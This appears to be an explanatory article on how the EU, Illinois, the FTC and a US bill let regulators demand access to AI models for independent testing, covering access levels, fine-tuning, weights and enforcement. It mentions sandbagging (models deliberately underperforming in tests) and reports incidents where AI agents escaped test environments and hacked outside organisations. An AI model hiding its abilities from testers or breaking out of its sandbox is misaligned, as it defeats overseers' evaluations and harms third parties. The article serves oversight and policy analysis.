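# Regulators' legal powers to demand access to AI models for independent testing

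## Kinds of model access and kinds of legal demand

In independent testing, someone other than an AI model's developer checks what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Some regulators can order developers to provide access for these tests, while other public bodies test only what developers agree to show them. What testers can learn depends equally on the legal basis for their access and on how deep that access goes.

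A developer might tell a regulator that its new model cannot break into a company's network without human help. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but refuse to use it because the developer trained it to refuse. The developer's staff may have tested it with poor prompts and no tools. The model may also have performed below its ability, either strategically or because someone trained it to, which researchers call sandbagging. In all four cases the developer's report would show only that the model failed the task, so a regulator that doubts the claim needs access that lets it tell them apart.

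### The model and what surrounds it

A large AI model consists mostly of weights. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a weight as a "numerical parameter" that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model, examine its internal workings and change it.

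Most developers of the strongest models keep that file on their own servers. Customers use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send an input to the developer's machines and get the output back.

Safeguards limit how much of a model's ability customers can use. Some are built into the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests. Others are separate, such as classifiers (filters that screen prompts and answers) and checks on who holds an account. Developers can also produce a helpful-only version of a model, which follows instructions without refusing the harmful ones. If the helpful-only version breaks into the test network and the public version does not, the difference is due to the safeguards.

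Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. It changes the weights and can remove the model's refusals or reveal a partly hidden skill. A tester can choose the examples without having the weights, because the developer can run the training on its own servers and give the tester access to the fine-tuned model.

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or fine-tuning. Testers who stop too early under-elicit, which means they record less ability than the model has. A finding that a model "cannot" do something therefore always depends partly on how well the testers elicited its abilities.

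### From the API to the weights

API access, also called black-box access, is the most limited kind of model access. The tester sends inputs and reads outputs. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who must wait for the commercial release faces the full set of safeguards, which can hide the model's full capabilities, and rate limits that may leave too few attempts for sound statistics. Earlier access through a special API removes some of these obstacles, but testers can still try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which prompts they think of.

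Grey-box access gives the tester more information or control than the API alone. The tester may get the helpful-only version, or the model's hidden reasoning (the working text it produces before an answer, also called its chain of thought), which can show whether a failure was a refusal, a mistake or something more unusual. Token probabilities are another common addition. A model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) before selecting one, and an ordinary API returns only the selected token.

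Testers who can see the probability a model assigns to each token may need far fewer runs. If a model produces the one correct command in 1 of 1,000 attempts, a tester who samples 100 answers has a chance of 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%, of seeing it at least once, and needs about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance. A tester who can read the probabilities can feed in the correct command and calculate that rate from a single run by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. This works for short answers whose correct form is known, but testing for a network intrusion with dozens of steps and many valid routes still requires sampling. Charnock and colleagues also warn of a risk to the developer, because evaluators may be able to use the probabilities to work out details of the model's architecture.

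Fine-tuning access lets the tester train the model on data the tester chooses. In the disputed case, the regulator could train the model on worked examples of intrusions and see whether its performance improves sharply. A large improvement after little training suggests that the model already had the ability, but the training could also have taught it. Any regulator that relies on the result faces the problem of telling these two explanations apart.

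Weight-level access, or white-box access, is the highest level. The tester can run the model and can inspect and alter its parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. The tester can also compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the result. A tester can use activations to build a probe, a small classifier that looks for internal patterns associated with deception or withheld skill, and can use gradients to search for weaknesses directly instead of guessing at prompts. The developer does not have to hand over the model file. Charnock and colleagues note that it can offer these tools through an API while keeping the parameters on its own servers, or bring evaluators on site. They also write that, as of January 2026, external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models, so the case for its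 value came from models whose weights are public.

The boundaries between these rungs are partly convention. Charnock and colleagues count access to helpful-only versions and raw reasoning as black-box, because the tester still only reads outputs. They class fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box, and count fine-tuning as white-box only when it uses a custom loss function (the score that training tries to reduce). A developer that announces "black-box testing" may therefore have given testers only a bare API or much more access.

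### Information and time

Charnock and colleagues separate model access from two other things a tester needs, information about the model and time to work on it.

They sort information into four groups, and in each the developer can disclose little or much:

- On training data, it may name only the topics it included and excluded, or it may let evaluators query the datasets.
- On deployment, it may share the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user writes to it) and a list of the model's tools, or the whole design of the software that runs the model as an agent.
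- On its own tests, it may offer a yes-or-no assurance, or full reports with transcripts.
- On safeguards, it may list them, or open up the thresholds and the adversarial prompts it used in safety training.

Some of this information could settle the regulator's doubt more easily than any experiment. A system prompt that forbids all talk of hacking would explain the failed task. Logs, the records of what the model did in each attempt, may show that it was two steps from success when a time limit cut it off. But this information is less reliable because it comes from the party under scrutiny. OpenAI once gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation was useful context, but METR had to take it on trust.

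The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers sign to show how they will meet the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. But according to Charnock and colleagues, external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. With three weeks or less, they argue, testers mostly run existing public benchmarks, basic prompting and standard attacks, because they lack the time to build new tests or rerun broken ones. Longer windows raise the risk that the developer keeps changing the model during testing and releases a different version from the one tested.

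More model access, information or testing time can partly make up for less of another. Token probabilities give firmer statistics from fewer samples, which helps in a short test, but extensive documentation is of little use to a team with four days to read it. Charnock and colleagues do not think the three are interchangeable. Even a tester with the complete training data would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers) through an API alone.

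From these parts they assemble three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | API before release, versions from during training, helpful-only version, hidden reasoning, classifiers on or off | System prompt and tools, topics in the training data, assertions about internal tests, design and performance of safety filters | At least 20 business days |
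| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's data, control over sampling, token probabilities, classifier responses | Adds deployment settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom loss function, direct access to classifiers | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

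The levels are meant to fill a gap in the Code of Practice. Signatories promise external evaluators "appropriate" access, which may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but the Code does not specify what those three standards mean in practice. Charnock and colleagues match them to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. They base this interpretation on public information and acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, think the leading companies can already provide AL2, and call AL3 experimental. Their description of AL1 as "minimal information" understates it, because AL1 includes the architecture and performance of the safety filters, which their own disclosure scale ranks as substantial. The one-week evaluations of the Claude models were too short to meet AL1.

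### Four legal positions

An access level describes what a tester receives, and the law determines who can demand it. Four legal positions are in use, and they differ most in what happens when the developer refuses.

The mildest compulsory demand is a request for documents or information. Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask a model's developer, which the Act calls the provider, for its technical documentation and any further information needed to assess compliance. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for failing to respond or for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

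The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, could only engage with them informally until 2 August 2026, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Lawfare). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. In the disputed case, such a request would give the regulator the developer's test reports and logs, but no new tests.

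To run new tests, the regulator needs the second position, in which it can demand access to the model. *Article 92* gives the European Commission this power, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extends the possible forms of access as far as the weights. The provider is again liable for refusing, and Article 101 lists refusal as a separate ground for a fine of the same size. The fine punishes the refusal, but the regulator learns nothing new about the model until the provider gives way.

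Lawmakers can also require the developer to hire a private party to do the examination, as Illinois has done. From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must retain an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, though the developer may insist on on-site review and forbid copying. The developer must then publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. A developer that refuses the auditor access breaks the law, but only the Attorney General can enforce it. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first breach and $3 million for a later one, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

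The Illinois audit also differs in what it examines, which is whether the developer complied with its duties under the Act, including its own published safety framework. In the disputed case, the auditor would check whether the developer followed its stated procedure before concluding that the model could not break into a network. The Act does not expressly give the auditor a right to run the model to test that conclusion. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* for deeper audits, with access to model internals, training processes and staff. They grade audits by how little the auditor has to rely on the company's word, and they judge that the two highest of their four grades are not yet feasible.

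The last position is access by agreement, which the UK and US government institutes for AI testing have relied on. If a developer refuses, the authority goes without the test. Even when developers agree, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment, according to Brundage and colleagues, who describe one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The Commission was in this position in May 2026, before its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, in The Decoder, reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos directly. The Commission's spokesperson could only say that an offer like OpenAI's would be "an ideal outcome"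 for the other talks as well. If the Commission had made a formal demand after 2 August, Anthropic could have faced a fine for refusing, provided that the Act applied to a model with such a restricted release.

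## The European Commission's power to demand access to a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to order a provider to open its model for testing. The power covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of the most capable models, classed as general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them and reduce the risks they pose to the Union as a whole. An access order follows a series of milder steps, some of which the Commission may skip.

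### From a written question to an order

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the AI Office said in a published FAQ that it prefers to start with informal talks, which it called "technical compliance dialogues". The office expected these talks to continue, and perhaps intensify, after August 2026.

If informal talks do not settle whether the model can break into a company's network, the first formal step is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information the AI Office wants, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

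Before asking for access to a model, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider about internal testing, safeguards and other measures against systemic risk. Article 92, in the European Commission's consolidated edition of the Act, leaves this choice to the AI Office, so a provider cannot insist on a dialogue to gain time. Testers could use the dialogue to find out which internal versions of the model exist and which tools the provider's staff use. This could help them draft the order, which has to specify what they want.

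Before evaluating a model, the AI Office must also consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The Board gives an opinion but cannot veto the evaluation.

The AI Office needs one of two grounds to evaluate a model. The first allows it to test whether the provider complies with the Act, but only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. This ground covers every general-purpose model, and in practice it requires an earlier request for information. Article 92 does not define "insufficient". The provider in the example could hand over thousands of pages of failed intrusion attempts and argue that nothing is missing. The AI Office could answer that these records cover only the prompts and tools that the provider's staff thought to use, so they cannot show whether the staff failed to draw out the model's full capabilities.

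The other ground is the investigation of systemic risks at Union level. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and the AI Office can use it without first requesting information. Article 92 mentions one trigger "in particular", a qualified alert from the scientific panel of 60 independent experts appointed by the Commission. The words "in particular" mean that the AI Office need not wait for one. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers lost control of their models. The Commission's account of the meeting mentions no alert.

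Once it has grounds, the Commission can demand access to the model. It must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for providing access, and the fines for not providing it. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, the demand takes the form of a decision. The provider can ask the EU courts to annul the decision, but bringing the case does not by itself suspend the duty to comply.

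Depending on the results, the Commission may use Article 93 to ask the provider to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action, which Lawfare compares to EU competition law.

Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini. Until then, the AI Office will struggle to justify testing these models for non-compliance. The systemic-risk ground, which does not depend on a breach, may already apply to them.

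### The forms of access

Article 92 describes access in a single phrase, "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The phrase doesn't mention the model's weights, which mostly determine its abilities, and source code is a poor guide to what a model can do. The Commission supplied the detail in an implementing regulation, adopted under powers in the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's power to demand access.

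Article 1 of the regulation sets out its two subjects, the evaluation of models and the proceedings that may end in a fine. Under Article 2, the access that the European Commission demands may include:

- access through APIs;
- "internal access", which has no definition but presumably means the interfaces that the provider's staff use;
- access to source code, the programs that train and run the model;
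- access to the weights;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- access to inspect and modify "the system state" during an interaction with the model.

The Commission can also demand every level of access that the provider grants its own employees, and the wording ("may include but is not limited to") allows it to go further. If a provider claims that some form of access is technically impossible, the Commission can respond by showing that the provider's own researchers already have it. To do this, the Commission must first know what access those researchers have, which is another reason to ask in a request for information or a structured dialogue.

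The main limit is that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". If the AI Office wanted to know whether the public version's safeguards stop an amateur from planning an intrusion, API access would probably be enough, and a demand for the weights would be hard to justify. It would have a better case for the weights if it suspected sandbagging, since the outputs alone might not reveal it. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request, so a provider's best argument against a broad one would be that the stated purpose doesn't require that much access.

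The provider must also ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Rate limits are an obvious example, since a test that needs 3,000 attempts to catch a rare success would take a month under a cap of 100 a day. Classifiers that block the testers' prompts and terms of use that forbid attacks on the model could also count as constraints. The Commission can address such obstacles in advance, because its decision may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long each answer takes) and throughput (how much work the system handles in a given time).

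Article 2 also lets the Commission require the provider to disable logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. A provider that could read the testers' prompts would learn which tasks they use, and it could train the model on those tasks or prepare its defence before the Commission reached any findings. But with logging off, the provider has no record of its own to compare with the Commission's if they later disagree about what happened during the evaluation.

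The provider must give access "without undue delay" and within the time limit in the decision. The regulation itself doesn't set a number of days. Before the deadline, the provider can ask for an extension, giving reasons, and the Commission then considers whether extending it would harm the investigation.

### Who carries out the tests

The AI Office has few staff to do this work itself. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

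The Commission can also appoint outside experts. Under Article 4 of the implementing regulation, it can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a standing list of those who qualify, appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

Article 3 requires the experts to be independent of every AI provider, not only the one whose model they test. The Commission must consider shared ownership, governance, management, personnel and resources. It must also consider any contracts between the expert and any provider over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments by the Commission. Each expert makes a declaration of interest and must remain independent throughout the appointment.

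The rule on contracts could shrink an already small pool of experts, because much of the experience of testing the strongest models comes from working with their providers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, sits on the scientific panel and co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release. Article 3 requires the Commission to take such experts' contracts into account but does not automatically bar the experts, so the Commission could decide that an old or minor contract does not disqualify someone.

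A provider may object to an expert in a reasoned submission but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the submission "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. It may also do so if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on the expert's independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether they have, or have access to, information security protocols. Experts commit to keeping sensitive information confidential and intact, and the EU's rules on professional secrecy bind them. Articles 3 and 4 set no technical standard for protecting model weights, although a thief who copied the weights could run the model without most of its safeguards. The provider could offer access on its own premises instead of sending a copy. Article 2 refers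 to "access to model weights" and does not require a transfer, so if the Commission wanted a copy, it would need to explain why working on site was not enough.

### What changed after the consultation

The Commission published a draft of the regulation in March 2026 and took comments from 12 March to 9 April, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarizes that draft, so readers can see what the Commission changed.

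| Subject | Draft, spring 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forms of access | APIs, internal access, source code, weights, hosting infrastructure, system state, employee-level access | The same |
| Logging | The Commission may require the provider to "disable and remove" it | The Commission may require the provider to disable it |
| Speed | Access in a timely and effective manner | Access without undue delay and within the time limit in the decision |
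| Time to answer preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least 21 days |

The list of access forms, which includes the weights and employee-level access, did not change after the consultation. Most of the changes that were made slightly favour the provider or clarify its duties. The deletion of "and remove" probably matters most. An order to remove logging could have meant deleting existing records or removing monitoring software from the provider's systems, and either could have weakened the provider's security. The final text only requires the provider to switch the logging off. The new wording on speed gives the Commission a firm date to enforce, whereas the meaning of "timely" could have been disputed.

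### Fine-tuning, helpful-only versions and old checkpoints

Article 2 does not mention fine-tuning, although testers who suspect that a model has a hidden capability would want to try it. The closest item is access to modify "the system state" during an interaction. That phrase most naturally refers to whatever exists while the model works on a task, such as the text in its context window, its stored notes and perhaps its activations. Fine-tuning changes the weights between interactions, so a provider could reasonably argue that the phrase does not cover it.

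Other parts of the list help the Commission more. Providers' researchers routinely fine-tune models, so employee-level access includes fine-tuning. A tester with the weights and enough hardware can also fine-tune the model without the provider's help.

The provider could still object that an implementing regulation may fill in the details of the AI Act but not extend it. It could argue that Article 92 gives the Commission "access" to a model, and that training the model on new data produces a slightly different one. The Commission could reply that Article 92 also allows "further appropriate technical means and tools" and that a modified copy is a tool for examining the original. The Commission has the better argument if it can explain why prompting alone would not answer its question.

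Hardware is a more practical problem. Performance, latency, throughput and access to hosting infrastructure all concern running a finished model. Fine-tuning a very large model takes extra computing capacity, and Articles 1 to 4 do not settle who must supply it or pay for it.

The Commission can demand access only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned". A provider might argue that this means the model it sells, and that a helpful-only version, which it never put on the market, is a different model. It could make the same argument about checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved earlier in training. Testers may want checkpoints to see when an ability appeared, or whether it seemed to disappear after safety training.

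The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models support the opposite reading. Under them, everything the provider develops from one large initial training run, before or after release, belongs to the life cycle of a single model, so a helpful-only version and an old checkpoint would both be forms of that model. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the implementing regulation also entitles the Commission to all "elements" of the model that it needs for the evaluation. And if employees use the helpful-only version for their own tests, employee-level access should include it.

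The Commission's position is weaker if the provider has no helpful-only version of the model. Articles 1 to 4 require a provider to give access but do not expressly require it to build anything. A provider that never trained a helpful-only version could say so, and one that deleted its old checkpoints would have nothing to hand over, since these articles do not require it to keep them. The Commission could argue that refusal training is a "technical constraint" that impedes the evaluation. That argument is easier to make about a separate classifier, which the provider can switch off, than about behaviour that training has built into the weights. If the argument failed, the Commission could ask for fine-tuning access and have its own experts remove the refusals.

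### If a provider refuses

A provider that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of turnover or €15 million under Article 101. Lawfare puts the maximum at 1% or €7.5 million, which does not match Article 101. Those figures appear in Article 99(5), which Mondaq describes as a rule for AI system providers that mislead national authorities or certification bodies.

A fine of 3% of turnover would have been a little under €400 million for OpenAI on 2025 figures, according to ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz*. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, it would be more than €9 billion by Lawfare's estimate. A company with modest revenue and very valuable weights might prefer paying the fine to giving access.

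The Commission has powers besides fines, but none would give it direct access to the model. Under Article 93 it can ask a provider to take measures that reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so a provider that blocks the evaluation also prevents this request. The Commission can ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model without such a finding, and Article 101 provides for another fine if the provider ignores that request. In urgent cases the implementing regulation also allows interim measures that keep a model off the market. ZDFheute reported on 10 October 2026 that a market ban was legally possible but not under discussion in Brussels.

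A penalty that grows with each day of refusal would put more pressure on the provider than a single fine. The implementing regulation mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules on time limits, but its recital on Article 101 describes only a power to fine. A provider would probably challenge a daily penalty for lack of a legal basis.

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no express power to enter a provider's premises and examine a model there. The Commission does have such a power for some AI systems, the products built around models. According to Mondaq, the AI Office alone supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and under Article 75a it can inspect that provider's premises and interview people. One example would be a chatbot running on its maker's own model. Inspecting the chatbot could turn up material about the model, but the purpose would have to be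 to supervise the system. The inspection would also be of limited use if the weights and the staff who work on them were outside the EU.

A foreign government could also block access. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tests major models itself, but ZDFheute reports that the agency waited months for access because the United States had temporarily halted exports. An EU official told the news agency AFP that this could happen again. Articles 1 to 4 contain no exception for a provider whose own government forbids access, so such a provider would risk breaking either EU law or its own country's law.

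A provider might also invoke the right not to incriminate itself. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may require a company to supply facts and existing documents, even if these help to prove an infringement. The Commission may not force the company to give answers that amount to admitting the infringement. Under that rule, the provider in the example would have to state which tools its testers gave the model, but it could refuse to answer a question like "Why did you fail to assess this risk properly?"

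*Orkem* probably does little to limit access to a model. The weights exist before the Commission asks for them, and what the model writes during a test is an experimental result, not a statement by the company. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights similarly excluded from the privilege against self-incrimination material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents and blood samples. A provider would have a stronger case if the Commission ordered the provider's staff to explain in writing how to bring out a dangerous ability that the company had denied. The EU courts have not yet ruled on these questions for an AI model.

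### The requests of August and November 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI companies. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed requests to more than 30 companies. On the same day, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quoted Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, as confirming that the requests had gone out that week. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, gives the date as Monday 24 August, which fits both reports. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because it is later than both reports.

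The Commission sent questions about copyright and summaries of training data to more than 30 companies, and questions about security to a smaller group of providers with the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how these providers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and how much access they give to external evaluators. The answers about evaluators' access could help the Commission if it later had to decide what access to demand for itself.

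It is less clear whether a provider could safely ignore these requests, which Mätzler says were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, as Mondaq describes them, a provider does not have to answer a simple request, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading reply. For general-purpose models, Article 101 also provides for a fine if a provider fails to answer a request under Article 91. Euractiv described a two-stage procedure in which companies are legally obliged to answer but face a fine for silence only if they also ignore a second request. The August requests were therefore formal, and a false answer carried an immediate risk of a fine. The consequences of silence were not tested, because every company replied.

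Reports in October gave the impression that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic a new request. On 9 October, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* named the two companies as recipients, which the Commission had not done before. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) linked the requests to cases in which the companies' AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had hacked outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which the Office had found insufficient, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

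These were most likely the August requests, with the names now public. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models, the same three subjects as in August. The voluntary documents are also consistent with the August date. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reported that the two companies had briefed the Commission by 31 July, two days before the powers took effect.

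The second request came on 6 November. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists that the AI Office was analysing the answers from August and had now sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the incidents. She mentioned no request between the two. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that the questions asked how many incidents had occurred, what kind had occurred in Europe, which models caused them, and what the companies changed afterwards. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

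The companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the Commission still lacked a full picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, and she thought the companies were sometimes unaware of what their agents were doing. Her complaint comes close to the first ground for an evaluation, that information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. Testing the model could show whether it tends to break out of a closed environment and how well the provider's safeguards stop it, but not how many incidents had occurred, because that information is in the companies' records.

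The Commission had announced no access decision under Article 92 by early December 2026. It does not have to publish every step, so an unannounced order remains possible, but public statements suggest there had been none. In November Virkkunen described requests for information as the usual first action and investigations as a possible next one. In an open letter that Uuk summarised that month, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. The Board met on 18 November, and Uuk's summary of the meeting mentions no such consultation.

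### Models still in testing

The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act applies to a model before its release. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing or development of AI models before they reach the market, and the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents both happened during tests. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) notes that Google reported on 18 September that one of its Gemini models had also entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares found that legal experts doubted how far the Commission's powers extend.

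The lawyers argue, against the Commission, that the exemption ends only when a provider places the model on the market by first supplying it there. No one has supplied an agent that escapes from a test. On this reading, if the model has not been placed on the market, the exemption still applies, whatever damage the agent has done. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, may apply.

A Commission official took a different view in the Euronews report. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but the Act would apply if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as in the attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the statement at length, says this broad reading could lead to the first legal disputes between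 the Commission and the companies.

The official's position has some support in the Act. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and an agent inside another company's servers is no longer in a laboratory. But according to *EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny*, that term means temporary testing outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval, to collect data and check conformity. An accidental escape has neither participants nor approval. Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument, because it requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. This duty would mean little if the Act did not apply to anything before release. A provider could answer that the duty covers only further development of models already on the market.

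If an agent ran on a model that customers could already buy, the company would find it hard to invoke the exemption for work before release. In some cases, answers to the Commission's November question about which models caused the incidents could settle whether the exemption applies without going to court. The OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. That was more than three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission can ask about July now, but if it fined OpenAI for what happened then, the company could object that the power to fine did not yet exist.

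The official's concession affects access to models more than the dispute does. If the Commission does not apply the rules during the test phase, it will not use Article 92 to order access to an unreleased model that has stayed inside its test environment. In the example, the Commission could not order a test of whether the model can break into a network until the provider released the model. Any earlier test would need the provider's agreement.

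## What other laws let regulators demand

Outside the EU, few laws let regulators run a developer's model themselves. US authorities can demand documents, and from 2028 Illinois will require developers to admit private auditors. Two bills in Congress would add to these powers, and one would give the federal government model weights. Older UK and EU laws on online platforms and product safety let regulators watch or test running systems, but they apply to an AI model only when it is part of a service or product they cover.

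### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the US ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. On 14 October 2026 it sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, relying on one unnamed person, wrote that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations. If those include outside testers, the FTC could obtain test results that the developers did not write.

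Section 20 of the FTC Act lets the agency demand documents, written answers, testimony and "tangible things", but it does not mention running a company's software. If a developer claimed that its model could not break into a company's network, the FTC could obtain the test reports and logs and question the staff under oath about when they stopped trying to get the model to break in. The FTC has no express power to order access to a helpful-only version of the model, which is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests, and repeat the tests.

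The FTC could argue that it can at least demand the weights, because the Act's definition of documentary material includes electronic files and a model's weights are stored in files. The developer would probably answer that Congress meant files that people can read as evidence, and that a demand for the company's most valuable asset is out of proportion to a consumer protection inquiry. I know of no court ruling on this point.

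A court would have to settle the dispute, because the FTC cannot enforce these demands on its own. The company can first ask the agency to limit or withdraw the demand. If the company still refuses, the FTC must go to a federal court. Under the lenient test from *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information. Relevance would be easiest to show if the developer had advertised its model as unable to help hackers, because whether the advertisement was deceptive would then depend on what the model can do.

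The FTC can also test the public version of a model as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards in place, or seek deeper access in a settlement. Its 2019 order against Facebook required regular outside assessments of the company's privacy programme for 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer could include model testing.

The federal government has used a broader power over AI developers once. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, that required companies developing the largest models to report their training plans, the protection of their weights and the results of their adversarial tests. The Act also mentions inspection of "premises or property", which might have supported a demand to examine a model, but the order required only reports. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

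### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would leave most testing to private organisations. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and put heavier duties on larger developers.

The federal bill would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A developer counts as large if it has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. As under the Illinois law, the auditor would check whether the developer follows its own published safety framework. The bill would give the auditor access to records, personnel and systems as well as the "materials" that the Illinois law provides. The developer could still insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no copies.

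The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation. The Department of Commerce would license these organisations, which would have to show they are independent of the AI industry and submit their proposed benchmarks and methods for approval. They would assess whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, and report at least every six months. Their assessments would cover internal use of models as well as public releases, so they could review a model before any customer had access to it.

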